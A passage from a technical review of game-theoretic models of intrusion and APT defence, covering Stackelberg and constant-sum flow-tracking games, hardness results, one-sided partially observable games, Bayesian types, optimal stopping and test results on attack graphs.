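The solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and plays a best response. The leader chooses the strategy that gives it the highest payoff given that response. For example, a defender who announces an inspection rate to deter attacks is a leader.

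Because the game is zero-sum, a leader that can commit to probabilities gets the same payoff in a Stackelberg equilibrium as in a Nash equilibrium. In the example with the console and the key server, the intruder expects $2/3$ whether or not it knows that the defender inspects the console two-thirds of the time. Commitment was valuable in the nonzero-sum inspection game because the defender could avoid losses that were not the attacker's gain. A zero-sum game has no such losses, so every hour of computing the defender uses has to count as a gain for the intruder, even if the intruder is a spy who doesn't benefit from it.

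To find the equilibrium, Sahabandu and colleagues use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a,d)$ of how good each combination of the attacker's action $a$ and the defender's action $d$ is in each state. In the usual form for average payoffs, suppose a move takes time $\tau$, yields a payoff $g$ and leads to state $s'$. The algorithm then shifts the estimate a little towards

$$g - \rho\,\tau + V(s'),$$

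where $\rho$ is the average payoff per hour and $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state. Subtracting $\rho\,\tau$ charges each move for the time it takes. The group's version has two time scales, so one set of estimates has nearly settled whenever the other changes. It converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium for the long-run average payoff, and the researchers tried it on attack data from RAIN.

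### One prize for whoever wins

In the single-flow game that Moothedath and colleagues published in *Automatica* in 2024, the defender has to guess the attacker's next node. The defender can miss the attacker even after guessing right, and can raise a false alarm after guessing wrong.

There is a single prize, $B$. The defender gets it if it catches the attacker or the attacker quits, and the attacker gets it if it reaches a target or the defender raises a false alarm. Provided the game ends, exactly one of these four things happens, so

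$$U_A + U_D = B\,(p_{\text{target}} + p_{\text{false alarm}}) + B\,(p_{\text{caught}} + p_{\text{quit}}) = B.$$

A game like this is called constant-sum. Subtracting $B/2$ from both payoffs makes it zero-sum without changing anyone's best response. Each state therefore has a single value, and the defender doesn't need to guess which of several equilibria the attacker is playing. Unlike in a nonzero-sum game, a defender who uses an equilibrium strategy is also guaranteed at least this value on average against any attacker, even an irrational one.

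When the rates are known, Moothedath and colleagues solve the game by value iteration. If $V(s)$ is the defender's expected payoff from state $s$ and $x(d)$ the probability that it chooses action $d$, each iteration calculates

$$V(s) = \max_x\,\min_a\,\sum_d x(d)\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,d)\,V(s').$$

This is a small linear program for each state. The values start at zero, except in the states where the defender has already won. They never decrease and never exceed $B$, so they converge without discounting. If the graph has no cycles, a single pass backwards from the targets gives the exact values.

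The stopping rule guarantees less than the paper implies. The algorithm stops when no value changes by more than $\varepsilon$, and according to one theorem the result is then within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium. But if each iteration closes only 1% of the remaining gap, a change of $\varepsilon$ leaves a gap of $99\varepsilon$. The test used a graph of the first stage of the DARPA red-team attack, with 30 nodes, 74 edges and 21 possible paths. The problem probably made no difference there, because the largest change was below $10^{-7}$ after 32 iterations, with a prize of 100.

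When the error rates are unknown, the researchers train a neural network to predict the value of every state from a pair of strategies. They then work backwards through the graph. At each state, they use the network's predictions for every combination of actions to fill the payoff table, then solve the linear program. On the ransomware graph, with a prize of 10, the average error over 100 trials was 0.0068. They also tried a greedy rule in which each player picks the action with the highest possible payoff, whatever the opponent does. Its average error was 1.36, and it gave wrong values for 8 of the 18 states that needed solving.

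The error grew with the prize. Moothedath and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability, but every value in this game is the prize multiplied by the defender's chance of winning, so an error of constant relative size would also grow with the prize. Training once with a prize of 1 and multiplying the results by the actual prize would avoid the problem.

It is unclear why the network is needed. Someone who can simulate the game can also simulate inspections, and could use them to estimate the error rates and then solve the game with the exact method. Inspecting 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign flows at each of 18 nodes would take 36,000 inspections, enough to estimate a rate of 0.2 with a typical error of just over one percentage point. By comparison, the researchers trained the network on 100,000 examples in their sensitivity tests.

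Making the game constant-sum also removes much of what made the earlier games realistic. Inspecting doesn't itself reduce the defender's payoff, so the only reason not to inspect is the risk of a false alarm. The attacker gets zero whether it quits or the defender catches it, so it has nothing to lose by continuing. In the one-round inspection game, the penalty for capture deterred the attacker. A defender can't use this model to decide how much inspection is enough to keep an attacker away.

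### What the hardness results rule out

Computer scientists describe the difficulty of finding equilibria with a class of problems called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but finding one may take extremely long. The search is like looking for a dead end in a vast city of one-way streets, where every junction has at most one street in and one street out. A driver who starts at a junction with a street out but none in must reach a dead end, but the route may pass through more junctions than any computer could visit, and there may be no shortcut. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe that PPAD-hard problems have no fast algorithm.

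Finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-round nonzero-sum game is PPAD-hard even with two players. Two papers from 2022 show that turn-based discounted games without a time limit are no easier, even though only one player chooses in each state and doesn't have to guess the opponent's simultaneous move.

In *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford consider games with any number of players using stationary strategies. They prove that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is in PPAD, and that it remains PPAD-hard when the game is turn-based. They also identify conditions on the rewards under which a fast algorithm exists for turn-based games.

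Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, prove that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is hard even in two-player, turn-based games with a fixed discount factor, and even when a certain fixed margin of error is allowed. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player decides whether to obey a mediator before seeing its own recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so finding a stationary Nash equilibrium is at least as hard. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for learning a coarse correlated equilibrium when strategies may change over time.

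The difficulty arises because each player must use the same probabilities every time a state recurs. A player's best choice now depends on what both players will do on later visits, which depends on the choice being made now. A time limit removes this circularity, because players who both see the state can solve a turn-based game backwards from the last move. A graph without cycles also removes it, because no state recurs.

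This covers most of the flow-tracking games. In the game of Misra and colleagues, an analyst who knew the rates could work backwards and solve a small payoff table at each node, because the defender has only two actions there. The semi-Markov and constant-sum games avoid the hardness results because they are zero-sum or equivalent to zero-sum games. The game with repeated attacks does return to its starting state, but only the two average payoffs link one attack to the next. Once these are fixed, each attack is a finite game in which every move lowers player $k$'s payoff by $\rho_k$, and one must then find two averages consistent with the result.

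The turn-based game with $W$ flows by Moothedath and colleagues also has a time limit, so neither hardness result applies to it. But the defender can't see which flow is malicious, so it can't solve the game backwards as if it knew the full state.

### A faster method for larger systems

Value iteration also becomes slow when a state is a long list of measurements instead of a node. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical low-rank equilibrium computation for stochastic games*, address this for moving-target defence, in which the defender keeps reconfiguring a system so that the attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. Their example is a power grid with up to 2,000 voltages, which the attacker can influence through three channels and the defender through five. The game is zero-sum and discounted, with a factor of 0.95 in the convergence test.

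A neural network estimates the value of each state. For 1,000 voltages, its main table of weights has a million entries. Tian and colleagues replace this table with a product of much smaller tables, whose size depends on a number called the rank. At rank 20, these tables contain a total of about 40,000 entries. In each iteration, the algorithm doubles the rank to allow for new patterns, trains the network on the values from the one-round games, then cuts the rank back by keeping only the strongest patterns.

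Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor and $\varepsilon$ the largest error that one iteration can introduce. After $k$ iterations, the distance from the true values $V^*$ is at most

$$\gamma^k\,\lVert V_0 - V^*\rVert + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term shrinks towards zero, but the second remains, and with $\gamma = 0.95$ it is 20 times the error of a single iteration. The proof relies on the game being zero-sum, as Shapley's does. In the test, the calculated bound was over a thousand times the measured error, so it is a poor guide to accuracy in practice.

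With 1,000 voltages and rank 20, the distance from a full-size network fell to 2.4% of its starting value within 120 iterations. With half as much training per iteration, it fell only to 44%. In the speed tests, at rank 10, the method used about one-twelfth as many arithmetic operations as the full-size network with 2,000 voltages, but ran only about four times faster. It used more operations than the full-size network with 100 voltages, and began to use fewer at around 500.

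Tian and colleagues conclude that the smaller network is more accurate than the full-size one because cutting the rank removes noise, but their comparison leaves some doubt about this. They found that cutting the rank changed the network's values by at most 0.033, and they put the full-size network's own error at about 0.43. A small change to inaccurate values could make them better or worse. The zero-sum payoffs are a problem here too, because the formula subtracts the cost of the attacker's effort from the defender's payoff, so the attacker gains from its own effort.

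The method doesn't solve the problem of unknown error rates, since it needs a model of how the grid responds to both players. Both players also see every voltage, so the game has no hidden intruder and no inspection that could give a wrong result. Flow-tracking games with one flow are small enough to solve exactly anyway.

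## Games in which the defender tracks a belief about the attacker, 2014 to 2026

The minimum-cut strategy uses the same inspection probability regardless of what earlier inspections found. A defender who remembers the results can do better by keeping a belief (a probability distribution over what the defender cannot observe) and updating it by Bayes' rule.

### What a fixed inspection rate throws away

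The earlier example had three equally suspect flows, one of them malicious. If $FN = 0.2$ and $FP = 0.05$ instead, and the first flow passes inspection, the probability that it is malicious falls from 0.333 to $0.2/(0.2 + 2 \times 0.95) \approx 0.095$, and the probability for each of the other two rises to 0.452.

The defender should normally inspect one of these two next. This has a 36% chance of catching the attacker, compared with 8% for inspecting the first flow again and 27% for picking a flow at random. If the inspection flags the new flow as malicious, the result is correct 93% of the time, compared with 63% for the first flow. This difference matters in the 2020 game because a false alarm ends the game. Leaving false alarms aside, a defender who inspects each flow once catches the attacker with probability 0.8, compared with 0.61 for a defender who makes three random picks. The best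 order may change if the first flow is one step from its destination and the others still have far to go.

### Why beliefs are hard to calculate in a game

Updating after an inspection needs only the two error rates, but updating after a move also needs the attacker's strategy. In the earlier example with three flows at similar forks, a benign flow goes left 10% of the time. If the malicious flow goes left with probability $q$, and exactly one flow goes left, the probability that it is the malicious one is

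$$\frac{0.81\,q}{0.81\,q + 0.18\,(1-q)}.$$

This probability is 82% if $q = 0.5$. If the attacker imitates the benign flows by setting $q = 0.1$, the probability is one third, and the defender has learned nothing. So the defender's inference depends on the attacker's strategy, which the attacker chooses with that inference in mind.

The 2020 game is also difficult because the attacker can't see the inspections and has to estimate which flows the defender has already cleared. A defender who wants to predict the attacker's next move then needs a belief about the attacker's belief, and so on. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019) gives these nested beliefs as one reason such games are so hard to solve, even when they are zero-sum. Without a time limit, many of the problems are undecidable, so no algorithm can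 solve every case. The models below all avoid the nesting by restricting what one side sees, what it can do or how it reasons.

### Common information

In *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2012; journal version 2014), Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues divide each player's information into a common part, which both players have, and a private part. They replace each player with an imaginary coordinator who sees only the common part. The coordinator chooses a prescription rather than an action. A prescription is a rule for choosing an action based on the player's private information, such as "inspect the console if your sensor raised an alarm, otherwise inspect nothing".

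Both coordinators know the same things, so the new game has symmetric information, and its equilibria correspond to those of the original. The coordinators can also share a single belief $\pi_t$ about the state and everyone's private information. If $\gamma^1_t$ and $\gamma^2_t$ are the prescriptions and $z_{t+1}$ is the new common information, the belief changes according to

$$\pi_{t+1} = F(\pi_t, \gamma^1_t, \gamma^2_t, z_{t+1}).$$

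The method needs the strong assumption that the belief update doesn't depend on the prescriptions, so the formula reduces to $\pi_{t+1} = F(\pi_t, z_{t+1})$. The belief then doesn't depend on anyone's strategy and can serve as the state of the game. An analyst starts with the last round, solves a one-round Bayesian game for each possible belief, and works backwards. Payoffs can be nonzero-sum, and Nayyar and colleagues prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind if the players may randomise.

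The saving can be large. In their example, the state is 0 or 1, one player sees it correctly, and the other gets a wrong reading a third of the time. After each round, the players share their observations and actions. Each round adds one of 16 combinations to the common information, so by the sixth round there are more than a million possible histories. But only three different beliefs can arise, so solving three one-round games is enough.

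The assumption holds in this example because the players share everything after one round. It also holds if nobody's actions affect the state, or if only one player affects it and the other immediately sees that player's actions and observations. An APT fits none of these cases, because the attacker changes the state and hides its actions. At the fork, the defender's belief was either 82% or 33%, depending on the attacker's strategy. For sharing to satisfy the assumption, the defender would have to learn each day what the attacker did the day before.

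Nayyar and colleagues explain why the assumption is needed. Without it, if one player secretly changes its strategy, the other keeps updating its belief using the old strategy, and the belief becomes wrong. The first player can work out both the correct belief and the opponent's mistaken one, and its best strategy may depend on both, so a single shared belief is no longer enough to describe the game. In security terms, this secret change is deception. The assumption is hardest to accept in such cases, which are also where a model of APTs most needs to work.

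### Letting the attacker see everything

A one-sided partially observable stochastic game removes the nesting of beliefs by assuming that the attacker knows the state and everything the defender has seen and done. The attacker is uncertain only about the action the defender is about to take. It can therefore calculate the defender's belief exactly, and the defender knows this. Few real intruders know this much, but a defence that works against such an attacker also works against a less informed one.

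In 2017, Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, presented the first general algorithm with a guarantee for these games. Their version is zero-sum and discounted. In each round, both players act at once, the defender gets an observation $o$, and the state changes from $s$ to $s'$. If the defender's belief is $b$ and the attacker chooses action $a_2$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi_2(s,a_2)$, the new belief after the defender's own action $a_1$ is

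$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_{s,a_2} b(s)\,\pi_2(s,a_2)\,T(o,s' \mid s,a_1,a_2)}{\Pr(o \mid a_1,\pi_2)}.$$

The formula still contains the attacker's strategy, so the algorithm solves a one-round game at each belief, in which the attacker chooses $\pi_2$ knowing how it will affect the defender's next belief.

#### Why the value function is convex

If the defender's complete strategy is fixed, the attacker, who knows the true starting state $s$, has a best response for each state, which gives the defender some payoff $\alpha(s)$. With belief $b$, the defender expects $\sum_s b(s)\,\alpha(s)$, which is linear in $b$. The defender can choose the best strategy for each belief, so the value of the game is the maximum of these linear functions and is therefore convex.

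For example, suppose one of two flows is malicious, the defender has one inspection, and neither player can move. Let $b$ be the probability that flow 1 is malicious. Inspecting flow 1 catches the attacker with probability $0.8b$, and inspecting flow 2 with probability $0.8(1-b)$. The value is the higher of the two. Its graph is a V that falls from 0.8 at either end to 0.4 at $b = 1/2$, so knowing which flow is malicious can raise the defender's probability of catching the attacker by up to 0.4.

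#### Bounds that close in on the value

There are infinitely many beliefs, so the algorithm can't calculate the value of each one. Instead, it keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value function. The lower bound is made of lines, each the value of a defender strategy. The upper bound is made of points that lie on or above the function. Because the function is convex, it can't rise above the straight line between any two of these points.

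In the example, picking a flow at random gives a lower bound of 0.4 everywhere, and the values at $b = 0$ and $b = 1$ give an upper bound of 0.8 everywhere. Solving the game at $b = 0.3$ gives a value of 0.56, which adds the line $0.8(1-b)$ to the lower bound and a point to the upper bound. This one calculation improves the bounds at many other beliefs too. At $b = 0.5$, for example, which the algorithm hasn't examined, the upper bound falls from 0.8 to 0.63.

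In the full game, the algorithm repeatedly simulates play from the initial belief, moving at each step to the later belief that contributes most to the gap between the bounds. It then updates the bounds at the beliefs it visited, in reverse order. Larger gaps are acceptable in later rounds because discounting reduces their effect. With a discount factor of 0.95, an error in round 20 counts 36% as much as the same error at the start.

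The attacker complicates the proof that the algorithm terminates, because a small change in the attacker's strategy can lead to a new belief very close to one already dealt with. Horák and colleagues therefore aim for slightly more precision than they need, so that each update also settles a small region around the belief. Only finitely many such regions fit into the space of beliefs, so the gap at the initial belief must eventually fall to the target.

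*Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2020) uses a version of matching pennies to show that the defender needs more than its current belief to play well. The same is true in the console and key server example from the start of this reference if the intruder chooses its target a day before the inspection. In equilibrium, the defender believes with probability $1/3$ that the intruder chose the console, and both inspections are then equally good. A defender who looked only at this belief could always inspect the console, but an intruder who expected that would always choose the key server. The defender therefore has to follow the plan it made before the intruder chose, which is to inspect the console with probability $2/3$.

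#### What the zero-sum restriction costs

Like Shapley's method, the algorithm needs the game to have a single value, which a nonzero-sum game may not have. If a zero-sum version of the game uses the defender's real losses and costs, its solution still guarantees the defender a payoff, but the strategy may be too cautious. For example, the model's attacker may stay just to waste the defender's time, whereas a spy who expects capture would leave.

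#### How large a game the method can solve

The 2017 tests include a search game in which an intruder crosses a graph while the defender patrols two zones. The intruder leaves a trace wherever it goes unless it waits one move to clean up. The number of states was a poor guide to how long a version took to solve. The largest version, with 4,656 states, took 27 minutes, but a version with one defender fewer and only 964 states took three and a half hours because a lone defender in the first zone is harder to coordinate with the other.

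Horák and colleagues (2019) apply the method to lateral movement. The intruder starts at one node of a graph without cycles and wants to reach the last node at the lowest cost. In each round, the defender places a honeypot (a decoy that detects intruders and slows them down) on one edge. An intruder who runs into the honeypot can stop and choose a new path from any node they control, while the defender can move the honeypot.

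The state is the set of infected nodes, so a graph with $n$ nodes has up to $2^{n-2}+1$ states, or 32,769 for 17 nodes. The original algorithm ran out of memory on half of the 11-node graphs, which have at most 513 states, because it must account for every path the attacker might take in every state.

Horák and colleagues therefore keep only the probability that each node is infected, which is 17 numbers for 17 nodes. This loses information about which infections occur together. If two servers are each infected with probability one half, the attacker may always hold exactly one, or it may hold either both or neither. The new algorithm lets the attacker choose whichever possibility is worst for the defender, so the result is still a valid lower bound. On 100 random graphs of each size from 5 to 10 nodes, this bound was never more than 1% below the original algorithm's upper bound. The algorithm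 used less than a gigabyte of memory on the 17-node graphs.

In this game the intruder always reaches its target eventually, and the honeypots only make the attack more costly. The convergence proof requires discounting, which this game lacks, but Horák and colleagues expect the result to carry over because every game is finite. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* has since given an algorithm for undiscounted one-sided games that continue until they reach a target state.

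*HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) extends the bounding method to games in which neither side sees everything, so the method no longer strictly requires an all-seeing attacker. The paper proves that the method gets within any chosen distance of the solution in finite time, though the game must still be zero-sum.

### Hidden types and perfect Bayesian equilibrium

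In the games above, the defender is unsure of the attacker's position. A defender may also be unsure whether a user is an attacker. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) describes how security games use Harsanyi's private types, such as a player's threat level, expertise or role. The other players update their beliefs about a player's type as they observe that player's actions.

The solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of a strategy for each player and a belief after every possible history. It has two requirements:

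- After every history, each player's strategy maximises its expected payoff from then on, given its belief and the other players' strategies.
- Beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. If a user of type $\theta$ takes action $a$ with probability $\sigma(a \mid \theta)$, the belief $\mu$ becomes

$$\mu'(\theta) = \frac{\mu(\theta)\,\sigma(a \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \mu(\theta')\,\sigma(a \mid \theta')}.$$

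A Nash equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by changing its whole strategy at the start. It can therefore include threats that a player would never want to carry out, which the first requirement rules out.

Suppose one user in ten is an intruder. Legitimate users ask for administrator rights 10% of the time. The defender can then lock the account. The defender loses 1 by locking out a legitimate user and 4 by leaving an intruder's account open, so locking is worthwhile if the probability that the user is an intruder is above 20%. The intruder gets 2 with administrator rights, 1 with an ordinary account and 0 if locked out.

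If intruders always asked for the rights, 53% of requests would come from intruders, and the defender would lock every account that made one. If they never asked, the defender would grant every request, and intruders would do better to ask. In equilibrium, intruders ask 22.5% of the time, which makes the probability behind a request exactly 20%:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.225}{0.1 \times 0.225 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.2.$$

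The defender locks half of the accounts that make a request, so an intruder's expected payoff is 1 whether or not it makes one. Most intruders therefore behave like ordinary users. The players' payoffs don't have to sum to zero.

Bayes' rule does not determine the defender's belief after an action that no one takes in equilibrium. If legitimate users never asked for the rights, there would be an equilibrium in which intruders never asked either, because the defender would lock any account that did. After a request, the formula would give zero divided by zero, and the definition of equilibrium would let the analyst choose the defender's belief. This equilibrium depends on choosing a belief that makes the defender suspect an intruder.

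Linan Huang and Quanyan Zhu applied this approach to APTs in several papers. *Analysis and Computation of Adaptive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) models an attacker who moves in several stages from a computer network to the industrial plant that the network controls. The case study is the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. The attackers tended to be stealthy and deceptive while moving through the network, and aggressive once they reached the plant. This fits the small example, where an intruder benefits from seeming legitimate only while it can still gain something later.

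Huang and Zhu's *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies* (2020) models a game in which both players have private information. Only the user knows whether they are legitimate or adversarial, and only the defender knows whether they are sophisticated or primitive. A sophisticated defender can therefore gain by appearing primitive, as an attacker can by appearing legitimate.

These equilibria are hard to compute because beliefs depend on earlier strategies, while the best strategies depend on later payoffs. The 2020 article starts with a guess at the beliefs, solves for strategies backwards from the last stage, recalculates the beliefs forwards, and repeats. The 2018 paper describes the belief by a few parameters and includes them in the state, so it can solve the game backwards. Both approaches suit a game with a few stages and types much better than one played on a graph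 with hundreds of nodes.

Rare attackers also remain a problem, as in the wireless network game. If only one user in 100 were an intruder, the defender would grant every request for administrator rights, even if every intruder made one.

### Deciding when to act

In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2022), Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler reduce the defender's belief to a single probability, that an intrusion is under way. The defender tracks this probability and decides when to take a disruptive defensive action, such as blocking outside access. This is an optimal stopping problem, which means a problem of choosing the best moment to act.

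Suppose an intrusion begins with probability 1% each day, and the number of alerts is high on 60% of days with an intrusion and 10% of other days. If the system starts clean, the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way rises to 6% after one high-alert day, 30% after a second and 73% after a third. If the third day is quiet instead, the belief falls to 16%.

With a single action available, the defender's best strategy is to act once the belief exceeds a threshold. The expected loss from acting now is linear in the belief, because it is the average of the losses from a needless action and a justified one, weighted by the belief. The expected loss from waiting is concave, because it is the minimum of many linear functions, one for each later plan. The beliefs at which acting is at least as good as waiting therefore form an interval. If acting is best when an intrusion is certain, this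 interval runs from some threshold up to 1. A defender with several actions available can use a threshold for each, under further conditions on how alerts relate to intrusions.

An algorithm that searches only among threshold strategies has to find just a few numbers instead of an action for every belief. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) takes this approach in a one-sided zero-sum game where the attacker also decides when to start and stop. In Hammar and Stadler's algorithm, threshold fictitious self-play, each side repeatedly learns the threshold strategy that responds best to the average of the opponent's past strategies.

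Their tests go further than those of most earlier models because they use an emulated network. Virtual machines and containers stand in for the servers, the researchers run real attack commands against them, and an intrusion detection system produces the alerts. They use statistics from these runs in a much faster simulation, where they train the strategies before testing them on the emulated network. Threshold fictitious self-play did better than a leading general-purpose algorithm on this problem. A related 2023 paper, *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Responses through Recursive Decomposition*, splits a larger network into smaller games that computers can solve in parallel. Its method also did better than a leading alternative.

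The accuracy of the defender's belief depends on the alert statistics, which come from attacks that the researchers chose. In the example above, an intrusion produces three high-alert days in a row 22% of the time. If a new kind of attack caused high alerts on only 15% of days, that probability would fall to 0.3%, and the belief would rarely reach the threshold. An intruder on an appliance that doesn't log centrally, as in the BRICKSTORM case, might cause no additional alerts.

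#### Acting on a conjecture

*Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024), by Hammar, Tao Li, Stadler and Zhu, drops the assumption that the players know the correct model. Each player has a conjecture, a probability distribution over possible models of the game, and the true model may not be among them. The player updates its conjecture by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, then improves its strategy by rollout, which means using the conjectured model to look a few steps ahead and assuming a simple fixed strategy after that.

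The four researchers prove that the conjectures converge to the models that fit the observations best, but these models can still be wrong. For example, a defender might consider only two possible rates of high-alert days, 20% and 50%, when the true rate is 30%. With enough data, the defender becomes almost certain that the rate is 20%, and it cannot tell from this belief that both models are wrong.

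The solution concept is a variant of Berk–Nash equilibrium. Each player's strategy is optimal given its conjecture, and the conjecture is the one that best fits the observations these strategies produce. A player can keep a wrong conjecture in such an equilibrium if the players never do anything that would expose the error. For example, a defender who never inspects a server gets no inspection results that could correct its belief that the server is safe.

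In testbed experiments based on an APT, the method adapted to changes in the environment and converged faster than current reinforcement learning methods, which learn by trial and error. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li and others, 2025) estimates the belief from random samples of possible states and groups similar beliefs together. Its method outperformed leading methods on several benchmarks, including CAGE-2, a simulated network-defence challenge. However, the attacker in that paper follows a given strategy, so only the defender makes decisions, and the results don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

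### A defender who acts at random times

All these defenders get some signal before their next decision. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, Willie Kouam and Stefan Rass assume that no alert arrives in time. Their defender therefore never updates its belief and treats the attacker as equally likely to be at any node except the targets. The defender returns at random times to protect $h$ nodes, and the attacker may move several steps between visits.

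If the attacker takes $\lambda$ steps per day on average and the defender returns $\lambda_D$ times, the next event is always a step by the attacker with probability $\lambda/(\lambda+\lambda_D)$. The probability that the attacker completes at least $n$ steps before the defender returns is therefore

$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\lambda_D}\right)^n.$$

When the attacker takes two steps for each defender visit, as in the tests, it completes a two-step path 44% of the time and a five-step path 13% of the time. Doubling the defender's visits lowers these rates to 25% and 3%, so more frequent visits help proportionally more against long attacks.

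The payoff is the probability that the attacker reaches a target before the defender's next visit, and the game is zero-sum. In the full-knowledge case, the attacker sees which nodes the defender has protected and picks the best remaining route, so the solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium. An attacker with no knowledge assumes every node is equally likely to be protected. In the remaining case, the attacker's belief is drawn at random from a distribution the defender knows. These beliefs are described as accurate in the abstract, but the defender can also shape them by leaking misleading information.

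Kouam and Rass prove that a defender who plans for this distribution does at least as well against it, on average, as one who plans for a fully informed attacker. In their example, there are two short routes, through nodes B and C, and each succeeds 80% of the time if unprotected. The attacker believes the defender is slightly more likely to protect B. The paper concludes that the attacker will go through B, but an attacker with this belief should prefer C. The deception still works if the defender protects C instead.

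The defender also has to choose a fixed set of nodes, because Kouam and Rass consider randomised responses hard to implement. In the illustration, a fully informed attacker succeeds 80% of the time whichever single node the defender protects. If the defender tossed a coin to choose between B and C, and the attacker knew about the coin but not the result, the attacker would succeed only 40% of the time. The restriction therefore makes little difference if intruders can see where the sensors are, but helps them a lot if they can learn only how often the defender protects each node.

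The tests use attack graphs for two industrial robots and for Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application. Kouam and Rass compare their strategy with protecting the attacker's shortest path:

| System | Nodes | Edges | Attacker's success, shortest-path defence | Attacker's success, optimal defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiR100 mobile robot | 16 | 24 | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| Unguard | 33 | 57 | 27.5% | 9% |

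These figures are for five protected nodes. On the MiR100 graph, all three assumptions about the attacker's knowledge gave the same defence because most routes pass through a few bottlenecks. On the Unguard graph, which has several independent routes, the three defences differed. Blocking the shortest path there mostly sends the attacker along a parallel one. Protecting the database server is a better choice, since it lies on the routes of two different kinds of attack.

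The sensors in this model never miss, which makes the figures optimistic. The payoff also covers only one interval between visits. If the attacker had an independent 9% chance in each interval, it would succeed within ten intervals 61% of the time. Because the sensors are perfect, finding nothing at a node would be strong evidence about where the attacker hasn't been. A defender who tracked a belief about the attacker could use such results even if they arrived one visit late.

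### How the models compare

| Model | What is hidden | Payoffs | Solution concept | Size solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nayyar and colleagues | Each side's private observations | Nonzero-sum | Markov perfect equilibrium based on common information | Two-round example with two states |
| Horák and colleagues, 2017 | The state, from the defender only | Zero-sum | Nash equilibrium, approximated by bounds | 4,656 states |
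| Horák and colleagues, 2019 | Which nodes the intruder controls | Zero-sum | Lower bound on the equilibrium value | 17 nodes, up to 32,769 states |
| Huang and Zhu, 2018–2020 | The user's type, later also the defender's | Nonzero-sum | Perfect Bayesian equilibrium | A simulated plant, a few stages |
| Hammar and Stadler, 2023 | Whether an intrusion is under way | Zero-sum | Nash equilibrium, approximated with threshold strategies | An emulated company network |
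| Kouam and Rass, 2026 | The attacker's position, and in some cases the defender's sensors | Zero-sum | Stackelberg equilibrium, or the best defence against a given belief | 33 nodes, 57 edges |

The two nonzero-sum models have the smallest examples or the fewest stages. The larger games are all zero-sum, and they can be larger partly because they leave out deterrence. Hammar and Stadler's network may be large, but their defender mainly decides when to act, whereas a defender on an information-flow graph also decides where.

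The turn-based game with $W$ flows suits belief tracking better than its size suggests. Both players see where the flows are, so the defender is unsure only which flow is malicious. With three flows, its belief consists of three probabilities, however large the graph is. On the 17-node test graph, the 816 combinations of positions, three possible malicious flows and two turns give 4,896 states, plus some in which flows have dropped out. That is close to the largest game in the 2017 tests. An analyst could make the game one-sided by letting the attacker see past inspections, and zero-sum by having the attacker minimise the defender's payoff. Solving that game would give the defender a strategy that guarantees a minimum payoff and, unlike the minimum-cut strategy, uses the result of every inspection.

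## How the game strategies have fared against simpler methods

Moothedath and colleagues tested the minimum-cut strategy on a file theft that RAIN recorded during a DARPA red-team exercise. The attackers used stolen credentials and copied files out with scp, a standard file-transfer program. The 13 attack paths use only 17 of the graph's 299 nodes. Each path starts at the command shell or the remote-login server, ends at the file that lists the computer's user accounts, and crosses one of the two nodes in the minimum cut. These nodes are sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights, and a database of login sessions.

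A minimum cut protects only the destinations the analyst chooses. The recorded attack went through an archive called secrets.tar.gz and then the login server, well before it reached sudo. If the archive left the computer at that point, a trap at sudo would have caught the attackers only after the theft.

### Inspecting more or less often

In the first study there are three tagged flows and two cut nodes, so the theorem gives $\theta = 1/2$. Moothedath and colleagues compared this with two lower rates. Each reward and loss is 1,000, as before. In each trial the attacker takes one of the 13 paths at random. The defender's average payoffs over 1,000 trials were:

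| FN | FP | $\theta = 0.5$ | $\theta = 0.4$ | $\theta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −19 | −224 | −637 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −233 | −422 | −718 |
| 0 | 0.2 | −101 | −295 | −619 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −280 | −439 | −677 |

Moothedath and colleagues conclude that this validates the theory, but it mostly confirms that a defender who inspects more catches more attackers. Without false alarms, the attacker's expected payoff is $1{,}000\,[1-2\theta(1-FN)]$. For $\theta = 0.5$ and $FN = 0.2$ this is 200, and the simulation gave 226, with a standard error of about 31. Inspections reduced the defender's payoff by at most about 7 per trial, so the defender had no reason to limit them.

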